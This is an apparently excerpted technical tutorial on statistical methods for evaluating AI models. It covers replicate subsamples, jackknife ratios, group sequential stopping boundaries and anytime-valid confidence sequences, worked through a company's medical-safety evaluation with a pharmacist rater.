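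An estimate of V from a few replicates is rough, so the interval must extend more than 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The multiplier that replaces 1.96 comes from *Student's t distribution* with k − 1 *degrees of freedom*, the number of deviations that can vary freely once their average is fixed.

Suppose the company has ten replicates of 100 answers and runs out of money after six. The unsafe rates are 12%, 9%, 15%, 11%, 8% and 11%, and their average is 11%:

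| Replicate | Unsafe rate (%) | Deviation from 11 | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 30 |

The standard error is √(30 / (6 × 5)) = 1.0 point. With five degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.57, so the 95% interval is 11% plus or minus 2.6 points, or 8.4% to 13.6%.

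This interval is for the population mean. The six replicates came from one pool without replacement, so they aren't quite independent. Each mean varies a little less than it would in an unlimited population, and a high mean in one replicate makes the others slightly lower because they can't contain the same answers. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (Duan, 2021) shows that these two effects cancel exactly in the difference between two replicate means. The spread between replicates therefore doesn't include a finite population correction, and an evaluator estimating the pool mean has to apply one. With 600 of the 1,000 answers marked, the correction multiplies the variance by 0.4, which reduces the standard error to 0.63 points and the interval to plus or minus 1.6 points.

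That narrower interval is right only for answers that already exist. If the model generates a new answer to each prompt, the repeat variance remains, and the correct interval is between the two in width.

A quicker calculation can catch arithmetic mistakes. For about ten replicates or fewer, the standard error is close to the difference between the highest and lowest replicate means, divided by the number of replicates, k. In the example, this gives 7/6, or about 1.2 points. Deming used this shortcut for the inventory and got $43,800, while the full formula gives about $46,100.

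The ordinary formula for a proportion also works for this example and gives a standard error of 1.3 points. A standard error estimated from only six replicates is typically off by about 30%, so the ordinary formula is more stable when the score is a simple pass rate with one attempt per item and no strata. Replicates are more useful when the design is complicated, because their spread reflects every random feature that differs between them, including strata, families of items, repeated attempts and raters.

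The National Center for Health Statistics measured how ignoring strata and clusters affects standard errors. Its Health Examination Survey examined 6,672 American adults, chosen by strata and in geographical clusters. For 30 subgroups, it calculated the standard error of the share of people with high blood pressure, both with the ordinary formula and with a variant of replication that repeatedly combines halves of the sample. The replicated standard errors were 12% larger on average, ranging from a third smaller to 69% larger. Some of that range was due to chance, since the replicated standard errors were themselves estimates.

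### How many replicates to use

The number of replicates finished by the time the run stops determines the multiplier for a 95% interval:

| Finished replicates | Multiplier | Compared with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 6.5 times |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.15 times |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.07 times |
| 31 | 2.04 | 1.04 times |

Two replicates give an almost useless interval, and having more than 20 or 30 adds little. The company should therefore base the size of its replicates on the earliest point at which it might have to stop. If that is after 200 answers, replicates of 20 answers would give it ten replicates, compared with two if each had 100 answers.

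Very small replicates have drawbacks. Fifty replicates of 20 would each contain two answers about children's doses, but 200 replicates of five couldn't all contain every topic. The t distribution also assumes that replicate means are roughly normal, but with five answers per replicate and an unsafe rate of 11%, more than half of the replicates would contain no unsafe answers.

Mahalanobis could work with two batches because each of his many zones supplied its own difference. India's National Sample Survey still used this design in its 2014 education survey, drawing two independent subsamples in every stratum. *Design-Based Inference under Deep Domain Stratification* (Goel and Bhattacharjee, 2026) analyses that survey. If two subsamples give estimates a and b, the formula above reduces to a variance of (a − b)²/4 for their average. Adding these variances over many strata gives a much steadier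 standard error than a single difference does.

Subgroup scores remain fragile because each division of the data leaves fewer strata and replicates to support them. Goel and Bhattacharjee propose reporting, next to each subgroup's figure, how many strata have data in both subsamples. An evaluator with ten replicates could do the same for each topic or language.

### Scores with a varying denominator

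Some scores are ratios whose numerator and denominator both vary, such as the share of unsafe answers among those that recommend a dose. One replicate might contain twelve answers that recommend a dose and another none. The second replicate's ratio is then undefined, so the company can't average the ratios across replicates. Even when it can, that average tends to be more biased than a ratio computed from all the data.

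Deming solves both problems by computing the ratio from all k replicates together, and then k more times with one replicate left out each time. Statisticians now call this the *jackknife*. The bias of a ratio is roughly proportional to one over the sample size, so comparing the full sample with slightly smaller ones shows how fast the bias shrinks. Extending that line to an infinite sample gives

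corrected ratio = k × full ratio − (k − 1) × average of the leave-one-out ratios

The variance is the sum of squared deviations of the leave-one-out ratios from their average, multiplied by (k − 1)/k. The method works as long as the rare kind of item appears in at least two replicates.

Deming's example concerns equipment on a telephone company's poles. One kind was so rare that three of his ten subsamples contained none of it. He found 77 pieces in total, which would cost $6,620 to repair, or $85.97 each. Recalculating this ratio ten times, leaving out one subsample each time, gives an average of $86.06 and a corrected cost of $85.20. The standard error from the same ten ratios is about $10, so the 77-cent correction hardly matters. The main benefit is a valid standard error even though some subsamples had none of the equipment.

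### A replicate left half done

The safest way to deal with a half-done replicate is to finish it. A company that has to stop soon can spend its remaining money on the open replicate instead of starting another. If it can't afford to finish the replicate, it should at least start no new tasks and let the running ones finish, because cutting them off would remove mostly slow tasks. Under this rule, whether a task starts doesn't depend on its own result or duration, so Wald's identity still applies if the tasks are in random order.

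Counting only the unbroken series of finished tasks at the start of the list is not quite safe either, because that series always ends just before a task that was too slow to finish.

If a replicate can't be finished, the company can leave it out or use part of it. Leaving it out wastes some work but keeps the arithmetic simple. It can also introduce a small bias, because a replicate with many slow tasks is more likely to be unfinished at the deadline. Spreading long and short tasks evenly across the replicates largely prevents this, since every replicate is then expected to take about the same time.

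Using part of it is reasonable when the pharmacist marks answers strictly in their shuffled order and stops for a reason unrelated to the marks. The part she has marked is then a smaller random sample, with roughly the right mix of topics. Duan's result covers groups of unequal size, so the variance formula needs only weights:

variance = sum of (replicate size × squared deviation) / ( (k − 1) × total number of items )

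Suppose she stops 40 answers into replicate 7, and six of those 40 are unsafe. The overall rate is now 72 out of 640, or 11.25%. The weighted sum of squares is 3,600, so the variance is 3,600 / (6 × 640) = 0.94 and the standard error is 0.97 points. With six degrees of freedom, the interval is plus or minus 2.4 points, compared with 2.6 without the partial replicate.

Keeping a partial replicate gains little, and the company will be tempted to keep it only when its rate is welcome. The company should therefore decide what to do with a partial replicate before the run begins.

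### Giving raters different replicates

The spread between replicates doesn't reflect an error they all share. If one pharmacist marks everything too strictly, every replicate mean rises by about the same amount and the standard error barely changes. Mahalanobis used separate groups of investigators for different replicates, which exposed differences between the groups. Fienberg and Tanur (1987) count his design among the ways of embedding an experiment in a survey. A company can do the same by assigning replicates to raters at random.

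Suppose one pharmacist marked replicates 1, 3 and 5 in the example, with rates of 12%, 15% and 8%, and another marked replicates 2, 4 and 6, with rates of 9%, 11% and 11%. Their averages are 11.7% and 10.3%. The difference is 1.3 points, with a 95% margin of plus or minus 5.9 points calculated from the spread within each pharmacist's three replicates. These results give no sign that one pharmacist is stricter, but with only three replicates each, a difference of several points could easily go undetected. If the second pharmacist's rates had been 19%, 21% and 21%, the difference would have been 8.7 points with the same margin, which is too large to attribute to chance differences between the replicates.

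The comparison can't show which pharmacist is right. Replicates marked by the same pharmacist also share that person's habits, so they are not independent. If the two pharmacists differ, the standard error formula for six independent replicates gives an interval that is too narrow. If six different raters mark one replicate each, the spread between replicates includes the differences between raters, and the interval is for the average rate that raters of this kind would report.

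Comparing subsamples does not reveal mistakes that all raters share or that an automated judge repeats throughout. To find them, Deming recommends an audit, which is a careful second measurement of some items from every replicate. In one of his surveys, the ratio of the audited value to the original value was above 1 in all ten subsamples, ranging from 1.0019 to 1.1045. If the original measurements had been equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of all ten ratios falling on the same side of 1 would have been about 1 in 500. The original survey had therefore undervalued the stock. An undervaluation of 1% would have cost the company $100,000 in taxes, so the management had the whole sample priced again with better definitions and training.

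### Stopping because a replicate looks good

Each finished replicate gives the company a new estimate, which makes it easy to stop at a favorable one. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 11%, and the company stops as soon as the running average falls below 11%, or after ten replicates if it never does. Every replicate is a fair sample of the pool, but the reported rate averages only about 9.7%. Nearly half of the runs end after the first replicate because its rate happens to be below 11%.

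In the worked example, this rule would have ended the run after two replicates, with a score of 10.5%. The next replicate, at 15%, would have raised the average to 12%.

If only the budget determines when a run stops, the evaluation software can hide the scores until the run ends so that nobody can act on them. A company that wants to stop based on the results can check them as replicates finish, but it has to plan those checks in advance and apply a stricter test at each one.

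## Stopping at planned interim looks

An evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the result is clear can use a *group sequential design*. Before the run starts, they fix the maximum number of items, when they will look at the results, and the total acceptable chance of a false alarm, usually 5%. They then divide this total among the looks. Medical statisticians developed these designs in the 1970s for clinical trials, where continuing after the answer is clear means giving some patients the worse treatment.

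At each look, the evaluator computes a *z-score*, the observed difference divided by its standard error, and stops if the score is beyond a boundary fixed in advance. A single test at the 5% level has a boundary of 1.96. With several looks, the boundary has to be higher at some or all of them.

### Two ways to share the error

In 1977 Stuart Pocock worked out the constant boundary that keeps the total false-alarm rate at exactly 5%. For five equally spaced looks it is 2.41, which means testing at the 1.6% level each time. Splitting the 5% evenly would mean testing at the 1% level, with a boundary of 2.58. That is a little stricter than necessary, because the looks share data and their false alarms overlap. McPherson's 1.07% level for ten looks comes from a boundary of the same type.

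Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls towards 1.96. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give it for five looks as 2.04 × √(5/k), where k is the number of the look. The lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023) list the exact boundaries, shown here with the significance level that each implies:

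| Look | Share of planned data | Pocock | Level | O'Brien–Fleming | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

When the gap between two models is large, Pocock's boundary is much more likely than O'Brien and Fleming's to end a run early. Suppose a new model's true rate of safe answers is 10 percentage points higher than the old one's, and the pharmacist marks the two models differently on a quarter of the prompts. A run of 1,000 prompts then has about a 68% chance of stopping after the first 200 with Pocock's boundary, and about a 5% chance with O'Brien and Fleming's.

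Pocock's boundary is stricter at the last look than O'Brien and Fleming's. A final z-score of 2.2, for example, crosses O'Brien and Fleming's boundary but not Pocock's. Pocock's boundary therefore needs a larger maximum sample for the same chance of detecting a real difference. In an example from the University of Washington's slides, a trial with a 90% chance of detection needs 165 patients per group without interim looks. With four looks, it needs up to 168 per group with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary and up to 195 with Pocock's. According to the same slides, Pocock recommends against using his own procedure.

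A high early boundary also protects against unreliable early data. DeMets and Lan point out that the first patients in a trial aren't always representative of later ones. In an evaluation, a fault in the scoring script may go unnoticed until after the first batch.

An O'Brien–Fleming design can still reduce the average sample size. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a three-look example in which the average sample is 80% of the size of a fixed design's if the difference is as large as planned, and about 1% larger than a fixed design's if there is no difference.

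A simpler rule, named after Haybittle and Peto, requires a z-score of at least 3 at every interim look and about 1.96 at the end. Because the threshold drops suddenly, a comparison could reach 2.8 at the fourth look and have to continue, then fall to 2.1 at the last look and count as significant, even though the newest data weakened the case. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary falls as steeply as possible without allowing this.

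### Two models compared look by look

Suppose the company wants to know whether its new model gives safe answers more often or less often than the old one. Both models answer the same prompts once, in random order, and the pharmacist marks the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The company plans to use at most 1,000 prompts and to look at the results after every 200.

A prompt counts as +1 if only the new model's answer is safe, −1 if only the old model's is, and 0 if both get the same mark. The difference between the models is the average of these values, and its standard error after n prompts is

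standard error = √( (share of prompts with different marks − difference²) / n )

The results at the first four looks might be as follows, with differences and standard errors in percentage points:

| Prompts | Only new model safe | Only old model safe | Difference | Standard error | z-score | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33 | 17 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 2.29 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
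| 400 | 58 | 40 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 600 | 90 | 60 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 800 | 123 | 79 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 3.11 | 2.41 | 2.28 |

An evaluator who tested against 1.96 at every look would have stopped after 200 prompts and reported a difference of 8 points. By 400 prompts, the difference is no longer significant even against 1.96. The run stops after 600 prompts under Pocock's boundary and after 800 under O'Brien and Fleming's. The company has to choose one boundary before the run, because stopping at whichever is crossed first would raise the false-alarm rate above 5%.

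The boundaries are easier to understand as the lead the new model needs for the run to stop. In this example, the new model is 16 answers ahead after 200 prompts, then 18, 30 and 44 ahead at the next three looks. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires the same lead at every look, about 32 answers here, which is hard to reach in the first 200 prompts. Pocock's boundary requires a lead that grows with the square root of the number of prompts, from about 17 answers after 200 prompts to 38 after 1,000.

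### Intervals that hold at every planned look

The same boundaries give an interval at each look:

repeated confidence interval = difference ± boundary × standard error

SAS's *The SEQTEST Procedure*, a statistical software manual, defines *repeated confidence intervals* as a series of intervals with a stated simultaneous coverage. For five looks at 95%, all five intervals contain the true difference in at least 95% of runs. In the example, Pocock's interval after 600 prompts goes from 0.1 to 9.9 points, and O'Brien and Fleming's after 800 goes from 1.5 to 9.5. Early O'Brien–Fleming intervals are so wide that they are almost useless. After 200 prompts, the interval extends 16 points on either side of the estimate.

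Because the stated coverage applies to all the intervals at once, any planned look can be the last. Jennison and Turnbull developed the method, and the summary published with *Discussion on a paper by Jennison and Turnbull* (1989) emphasizes that it doesn't depend on a rigidly enforced stopping rule. DeMets and Lan describe trials that ended before reaching a boundary because of side effects or outside news. They note that such a trial can't claim a significant result. It can still report its repeated confidence interval.

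This freedom makes the intervals wider. *Exact inference for adaptive group sequential designs* (2002) notes that they don't use all the permitted error. An evaluator who followed the stopping rule exactly can usually get a narrower interval by ranking the possible outcomes, as for the median-unbiased estimate. Neither interval corrects the reported difference, which is still too high on average in runs that stopped early for a high result.

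### Looks at unplanned sizes

The boundaries in the table assume equally spaced looks, but batches finish late and meetings are scheduled by date rather than by the amount of data collected. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 patients, planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth look, the z-score of 2.82 exceeded the boundary of 2.23, and the monitoring board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics later objected that the design required equal numbers of deaths between looks and that the actual numbers had been unequal.

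The trial and the discussion that followed led DeMets and Lan to propose *error spending* in 1983. Instead of fixing the boundaries, the evaluator fixes how much of the 5% they may have spent by the time a share t of the planned data is in. At each look, they compare this amount with what they have already spent. Software then finds the boundary that gives exactly the remaining chance of a first false alarm at that look. Two common spending functions imitate the boundaries above:

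O'Brien–Fleming type: 4 × (1 − Φ(2.24 / √t))

Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.72t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The functions release the error at very different rates:

| Share of planned data | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

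In an O'Brien–Fleming example from the University of Washington, looks at 29%, 55% and 100% of the planned data have boundaries of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. For the company, those looks would come after 290, 550 and 1,000 prompts.

Error spending doesn't require a fixed number of looks, but the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. A manager who asks for an extra look because the new model is close to the boundary breaks this condition. DeMets and Lan report that the effect on the false-alarm rate is very small with the usual spending functions, even if the looks become more than twice as frequent once a trend appears. Someone who deliberately timed the looks to exploit a badly chosen function could double the rate. The University of Washington still advises fixing the schedule in advance.

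The share t is a share of information, defined as one divided by the variance of the estimate. For the population mean, it equals the share of items. For the pool mean, later items add more information because of the finite population correction. If the company plans to mark at most 800 of a pool of 1,000 existing answers, the first 400 provide only 17% of the information about the pool mean that all 800 would.

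*A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) calls spending functions heuristics and uses optimization instead. It says spending functions are still the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that all these boundaries assume approximately normal z-scores and a known correlation between looks. The normal approximation is poor at an early look with few replicates. With five finished replicates, a difference of 2.5 standard errors appears to pass Pocock's boundary, but its significance level under the t distribution is 6.7%, far above the required 1.6%. The University of Washington addresses this by computing the significance level from the t distribution and comparing it with the boundary's level.

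### Reasons to stop

A clear difference is only one reason to end a run. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, list six, and each requires protection against a particular mistake:

| Reason | Condition at a planned look | Mistake to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | The interval for the difference excludes zero | Reporting a difference that doesn't exist |
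| Threshold crossed | The interval for the score is entirely above or below the threshold | Putting the model on the wrong side |
| Equivalence | The interval for the difference is entirely within a chosen margin | Missing a difference larger than the margin |
| Enough precision | The interval is narrower than a target | Reporting an interval that misses the true value |
| Diminishing returns | Another batch would hardly narrow the interval | Reporting an interval that misses the true value |
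| Futility | A clear result by the end is unlikely | Giving up on a real difference |

Repeated confidence intervals guard against the mistakes in the first five rows. Futility needs a separate calculation.

Establishing equivalence often takes more data than detecting a clear difference. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish equivalence, because the interval may still include large differences. In the company's comparison, the interval at the last O'Brien–Fleming look extends about 3.2 points on either side of the estimate, so the company couldn't establish equivalence within 3 points even if the two models scored the same. With a margin of 5 points, it could establish equivalence if the observed difference were below 1.8 points.

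Pilditch considers precision the natural reason to stop when the goal is to describe a model rather than test a hypothesis. In a group sequential design with five looks, however, Pocock's interval is 23% wider than an ordinary one, so reaching the same width takes about 50% more items. Width depends mostly on the number of items, so an evaluator who can guess the variance may do better to fix the sample size in advance. An evaluator who does stop on precision should also set a minimum number of items, because the usual formula gives an interval of zero width after ten safe answers out of ten.

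Evaluators can also work out the diminishing returns largely in advance. Going from 200 to 400 items narrows the interval by 29%, while going from 800 to 1,000 narrows it by 11%.

Stopping for futility can't cause a false alarm, because it only ends runs without a finding. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the belief that it can as a common misconception. Stopping for futility does lower the chance of detecting a real difference. Evaluators can judge futility by *conditional power*, the chance of a significant result at the end given the data so far. Ciolino and colleagues say trials typically count as futile when conditional power is below 10% to 20%.

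Suppose in another comparison the new model is only 5 answers ahead after 400 prompts. To pass the last O'Brien–Fleming boundary, it needs to be about 32 ahead after 1,000, so it must gain another 27 in the remaining 600. The chance of this is about 5% if the true difference is the 1.25 points observed so far, and about 59% if it is the 5 points the company hoped for. Because the chance depends so much on the assumed difference, the company has to decide beforehand which assumption to use.

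Futility rules are often advisory. *Non-binding* boundaries keep the false-alarm rate at 5% even if the evaluator ignores the advice and continues, as *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) explains. To achieve this, the evaluator calculates the boundaries for declaring a clear difference as if there were no futility rule.

### Savings on a vision benchmark

Arviv and colleagues at IBM tested these ideas on stored answers from 206 vision-language models. The answers came from a public leaderboard, and another language model scored them. The full benchmark had 14,400 examples, and a model's overall score was the unweighted average of its scores on the individual datasets. Each run began with 600 examples, added 100 at a time, and used Pocock's spending function to account for the repeated looks.

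A run needed about 20% of the examples to estimate one model's score with an interval of ±2.5 points, about 15% for ±3 points, and about half for ±1.5 points. Stopping at the point of diminishing returns saved 44% of the examples and widened the interval by only 0.13 points on each side.

Even the full benchmark left an interval 2.7 points wide, compared with 2.9 points at 8,000 examples. Arviv and colleagues attribute much of this plateau to small, highly variable datasets, which count as much as large ones in the average. Extra examples from the large datasets can't remove that uncertainty. The intervals also describe the population behind the benchmark, since an interval for the pool of stored answers would have shrunk to zero once all of them were used.

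The 80% saving is relative to running every example. A fixed sample of the right size would have used even fewer examples, because its interval doesn't have to be widened for repeated looks. Adding 100 examples at a time allows up to 139 looks, and the Pocock multiplier is already 2.56 for ten equally spaced looks. But the sequential method doesn't require the evaluator to know the right size beforehand.

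Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, stopping when the difference became significant. They usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the models were more than 2 points apart. For pairs less than 1.2 points apart, they typically ran the whole benchmark without getting a clear result. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, likewise concludes that how much sequential methods save depends on difficulty.

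More practical tests gave smaller savings. When a new model had to beat the old one by at least 2 points, and runs could also stop once that looked unlikely, the average run used 63% of the examples. Ranking five of the top 15 models took 60%. Screening all 206 models saved more. Discarding those below 60 points and estimating the rest to within 2 points took 30% of the total budget, compared with 50% without the cut-off.

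A fixed sample of 1,200 examples, 200 from each dataset, separated 55% of the pairs, while the sequential method separated 76%. But the sequential method could use up to 14,400 examples. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the fixed-size test is more powerful for a given number of examples, so a single test on the full benchmark should separate at least as many pairs as the sequential method. The 21-point gain comes from allowing more data, and the interim looks let the easier pairs use less of it. Arviv and colleagues also say that users can't see when the fixed sample fails, but an evaluator who reports an interval would see that it includes zero.

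The 5% error rate applies to each pair of models separately. Arviv and colleagues note that multiple comparisons need a further correction, which they leave out for simplicity. If an evaluator ranks five equally good models by testing all ten pairs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is about 29%, assuming independent scores with equal variances. Testing each pair at the 0.5% level would keep that chance below 5%, but the runs would take longer.

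Arviv and colleagues also claim that a user can in principle stop for any reason, such as a tight budget, and keep the statistical guarantees. With repeated confidence intervals, this is true at the planned looks. The guarantees don't cover checking the results between batches or adding new examples after an inconclusive final look, because the boundaries don't account for the added chance of error from those extra looks. Arviv and colleagues' method assumes that the number of looks is fixed in advance. An evaluator who wants to watch the results continuously and stop at any moment needs a different kind of interval.

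## Confidence intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

An evaluator who wants to be free to stop a run at any moment needs an *anytime-valid* method, which keeps its stated error rate at every stopping time, including one chosen after seeing the data. The evaluator can then check the results after every answer, stop for any reason, or add new items after an inconclusive run. These methods rely on the fact that nobody can expect to make money by betting at fair odds.

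### Betting against a hypothesis

Suppose the company's old model gives safe answers 70% of the time, and the pharmacist marks the new model's answers one by one. An imaginary gambler thinks the new model is better, so he bets against the hypothesis that its rate is also 70%. He starts with one unit of money. Before each mark he chooses a stake λ, and the mark then multiplies his wealth by

1 + λ × (result − 0.7)

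where the result is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With a stake of 1, a safe answer multiplies his wealth by 1.3 and an unsafe one by 0.3. If the true rate is 70%, the average factor is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, so the bet is fair. With a stake of 0.5 the factors are 1.15 and 0.65, and the average is again 1. The gambler may change his stake before every answer in the light of earlier ones, but he may never stake so much that he could end up in debt.

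Five answers change his wealth as follows:

| Answer | Wealth with stake 0.5 | Wealth with stake 1 |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| safe | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| unsafe | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| safe | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| safe | 1.14 | 0.86 |

The larger stake lost money even though four of the five answers were safe, which is more than 70%. It also loses in the long run. If the new model's true rate of safe answers is 80%, a gambler who always stakes 1 will almost certainly lose nearly everything eventually, while one who always stakes 0.5 needs about 120 answers on average to reach a wealth of 20.

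Now suppose the hypothesis is true and the gambler plans to leave as soon as he has 20 units. If he gets there with probability q, his average final wealth is at least 20q. Fair bets keep that average at 1, so q can be at most 1 in 20. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

The inequality has no time limit, so the company can watch the gambler's wealth forever and still have at most a 5% chance of ever seeing it reach 20. With ordinary tests at the 5% level, unlimited looks make a false alarm certain eventually. The inequality holds only if the gambler can't go into debt. The coin-tossing gambler who always leaves one unit ahead needs unlimited credit to do so.

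Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, define an *e-process* as a running measure of evidence that never falls below zero and whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth is an e-process. The definition allows expected values below 1 in order to cover hypotheses such as "the rate is 70% or less", under which his bets may be worse than fair. High wealth is evidence against the hypothesis, but low wealth isn't evidence for it, because the gambler may have chosen bad stakes.

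### From wealth to an interval

To get an interval, the company needs one gambler for each candidate value of the safe rate. The gambler who bets against the candidate m multiplies his wealth by 1 + λ × (result − m) after each answer. The company drops a candidate as soon as the wealth of the gambler betting against it reaches 20, and reports the range of the remaining candidates. The gambler who bets against the true rate reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs, so in at least 95% of runs every interval from the first answer to the last contains the true rate. A series of intervals with this property is a *confidence sequence*. It needs no correction for the number of candidates, because only one of them is the true rate.

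The stakes can follow any rule that uses only past results. A simple one estimates the safe rate before each answer as (safe answers so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2). The gambler against m then chooses the stake that would make his wealth grow fastest if the estimate were right:

λ = (estimate − m) / ( m(1 − m) )

With this stake, a safe answer multiplies his wealth by estimate/m, and an unsafe one by (1 − estimate)/(1 − m). Take the gambler against 50% when the first three answers are safe. The estimates before them are 50%, 67% and 75%, so the factors are 1, 1.33 and 1.5, and his wealth is 2. If 90% of the answers keep coming back safe, the wealth against four candidates develops like this:

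| Candidate | 10 answers, 9 safe | 20 answers, 18 safe | 40 answers, 36 safe | 60 answers, 54 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.3 | 263 | over 20 | over 20 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1.7 | 12 | 104 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first 20 answers rule out the candidate value 50%, and the first 60 rule out 70%, leaving candidates from about 73% to 98%.

The guarantee covers all the intervals at once, so the company doesn't need a proper stopping rule. Khosravi and Huo prove that it holds at any random time, including one that depends on later results. An evaluator who picks the most flattering cut-off from a finished log still has a valid interval at that point. The interval also stays valid for the unbroken series of finished tasks at the start of a list, even though the score on those tasks can be biased.

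### Betting on a finite pool

If the target is the pool mean, each mark changes what the remaining answers must look like under a given hypothesis, so the odds have to change too. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 existing answers, and a gambler bets against the candidate 70%, which means 700 safe answers. After 200 marks, 160 of them safe, the other 800 answers would have to contain 540 safe ones. The next bet is therefore against 67.5% instead of 70%. In general, the fair odds after n marks with s safe answers come from

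expected rate of the next answer = (N × m − s) / (N − n)

where N is the size of the pool. Once the pharmacist has found 701 safe answers, the candidate 70% is impossible and the company can drop it without any bet.

This adjustment serves the same purpose as the finite population correction. With 70% of the answers safe and the same staking rule as before, the interval after 500 marks extends about 5.2 points on either side, compared with 7.1 for the population mean. After 900 marks it extends about 1.9 points, compared with 5.4. The pharmacist has to mark the answers in a random order that nobody changes in response to the results. Khosravi and Huo recommend using a recorded seed to draw that order before the run.

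### What the freedom to stop costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest comparison between an interval for one planned analysis and an interval for any stopping time. It assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of items n, the interval extends

√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

on either side of the average, which is 4.3 points for 1,000 items at the 95% level. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns this into a confidence sequence by spending the 5% error over all possible sample sizes. The interval after n items uses an error of 6α/(π²n²) instead of α, and these amounts add up to α. After 1,000 items, the permitted error is only about 3 in 100 million, and the interval extends 9.5 points. It takes about 5,800 items to get back to 4.3.

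Betting narrows this gap considerably. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed betting intervals for any score between 0 and 1, including a version for sampling without replacement. Hoeffding's interval has the same width whether half the answers are safe or nearly all of them are. A gambler who sees that the results hardly vary can stake more, so false candidates drop out sooner. The table gives the distance from the score to the ends of the interval after 1,000 answers, in percentage points, averaged over the two sides where they differ. The betting row uses the staking rule above, and all rows are for the population mean:

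| Interval | 70% safe | 90% safe | 99% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one planned analysis | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Pocock, five planned looks | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Hoeffding, one planned analysis | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Betting, any stopping time | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Hoeffding, any stopping time | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The first two rows depend on the normal approximation, while the other three hold exactly at any sample size.

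Asiaee compared betting intervals with the Hoeffding sequence in tests of how well explanations describe the inner workings of neural networks. Each test changes something inside a network and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. To certify a claim, the Hoeffding sequence needed 10 to 30 times as many tests as betting intervals did. Many of the claims were that an explanation is nearly always right, so the scores varied little. The difference would be smaller for a model that passes 70% of its items, because its scores would vary more.

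Even with betting, being able to stop at any time requires many more answers. When 70% of answers are safe, the betting interval needs about 3,600 answers to be as narrow as the ordinary interval at 1,000. A design with five planned looks and Pocock's boundary reaches the same width with only about 1,500.

The comparison of the company's two models shows the same drawback. A gambler who bets that the new model is better multiplies his wealth by 1 + λ when only the new model's answer is safe and by 1 − λ when only the old model's is. Because either model could be the better one, he bets half his money on each. He doesn't know the best stake λ, so he can divide each half equally among the five stakes that Khosravi and Huo use by default: 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. At the four looks in the earlier example, after 200, 400, 600 and 800 prompts, his total wealth is 2.7, 1.4, 3.7 and 17. None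 of these reaches the 20 needed to stop, whereas Pocock's boundary would have ended the run after 600 prompts and O'Brien and Fleming's after 800.

A group sequential design is the better choice for an evaluator who can commit to a few interim looks at the results. A confidence sequence is worth its wider intervals when the evaluator can't say in advance when the looks will come or how large the run might grow.

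The staking rule affects the method's speed but not its error rate, and a bad rule can make it very slow. Khosravi and Huo simulated six models whose success rates ran from 50% to 60% in steps of two points. After 20,000 items, always staking 0.25 had established only 7 of the 15 true differences, while the mixture of five stakes had established 14.

### Problems that a valid interval leaves open

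As with planned looks, a valid interval doesn't make the stopped score unbiased. Suppose the true safe rate is 80% and the company stops as soon as the gambler who stakes 0.5 against the candidate 70% has 20 units. The earliest he can reach 20 is after 22 answers, all of them safe, and the company then reports 100%. It reports 86% if the run stops after about 50 answers, and 77% if the run lasts 300. The average over all runs is about 83%, which is three points too high.

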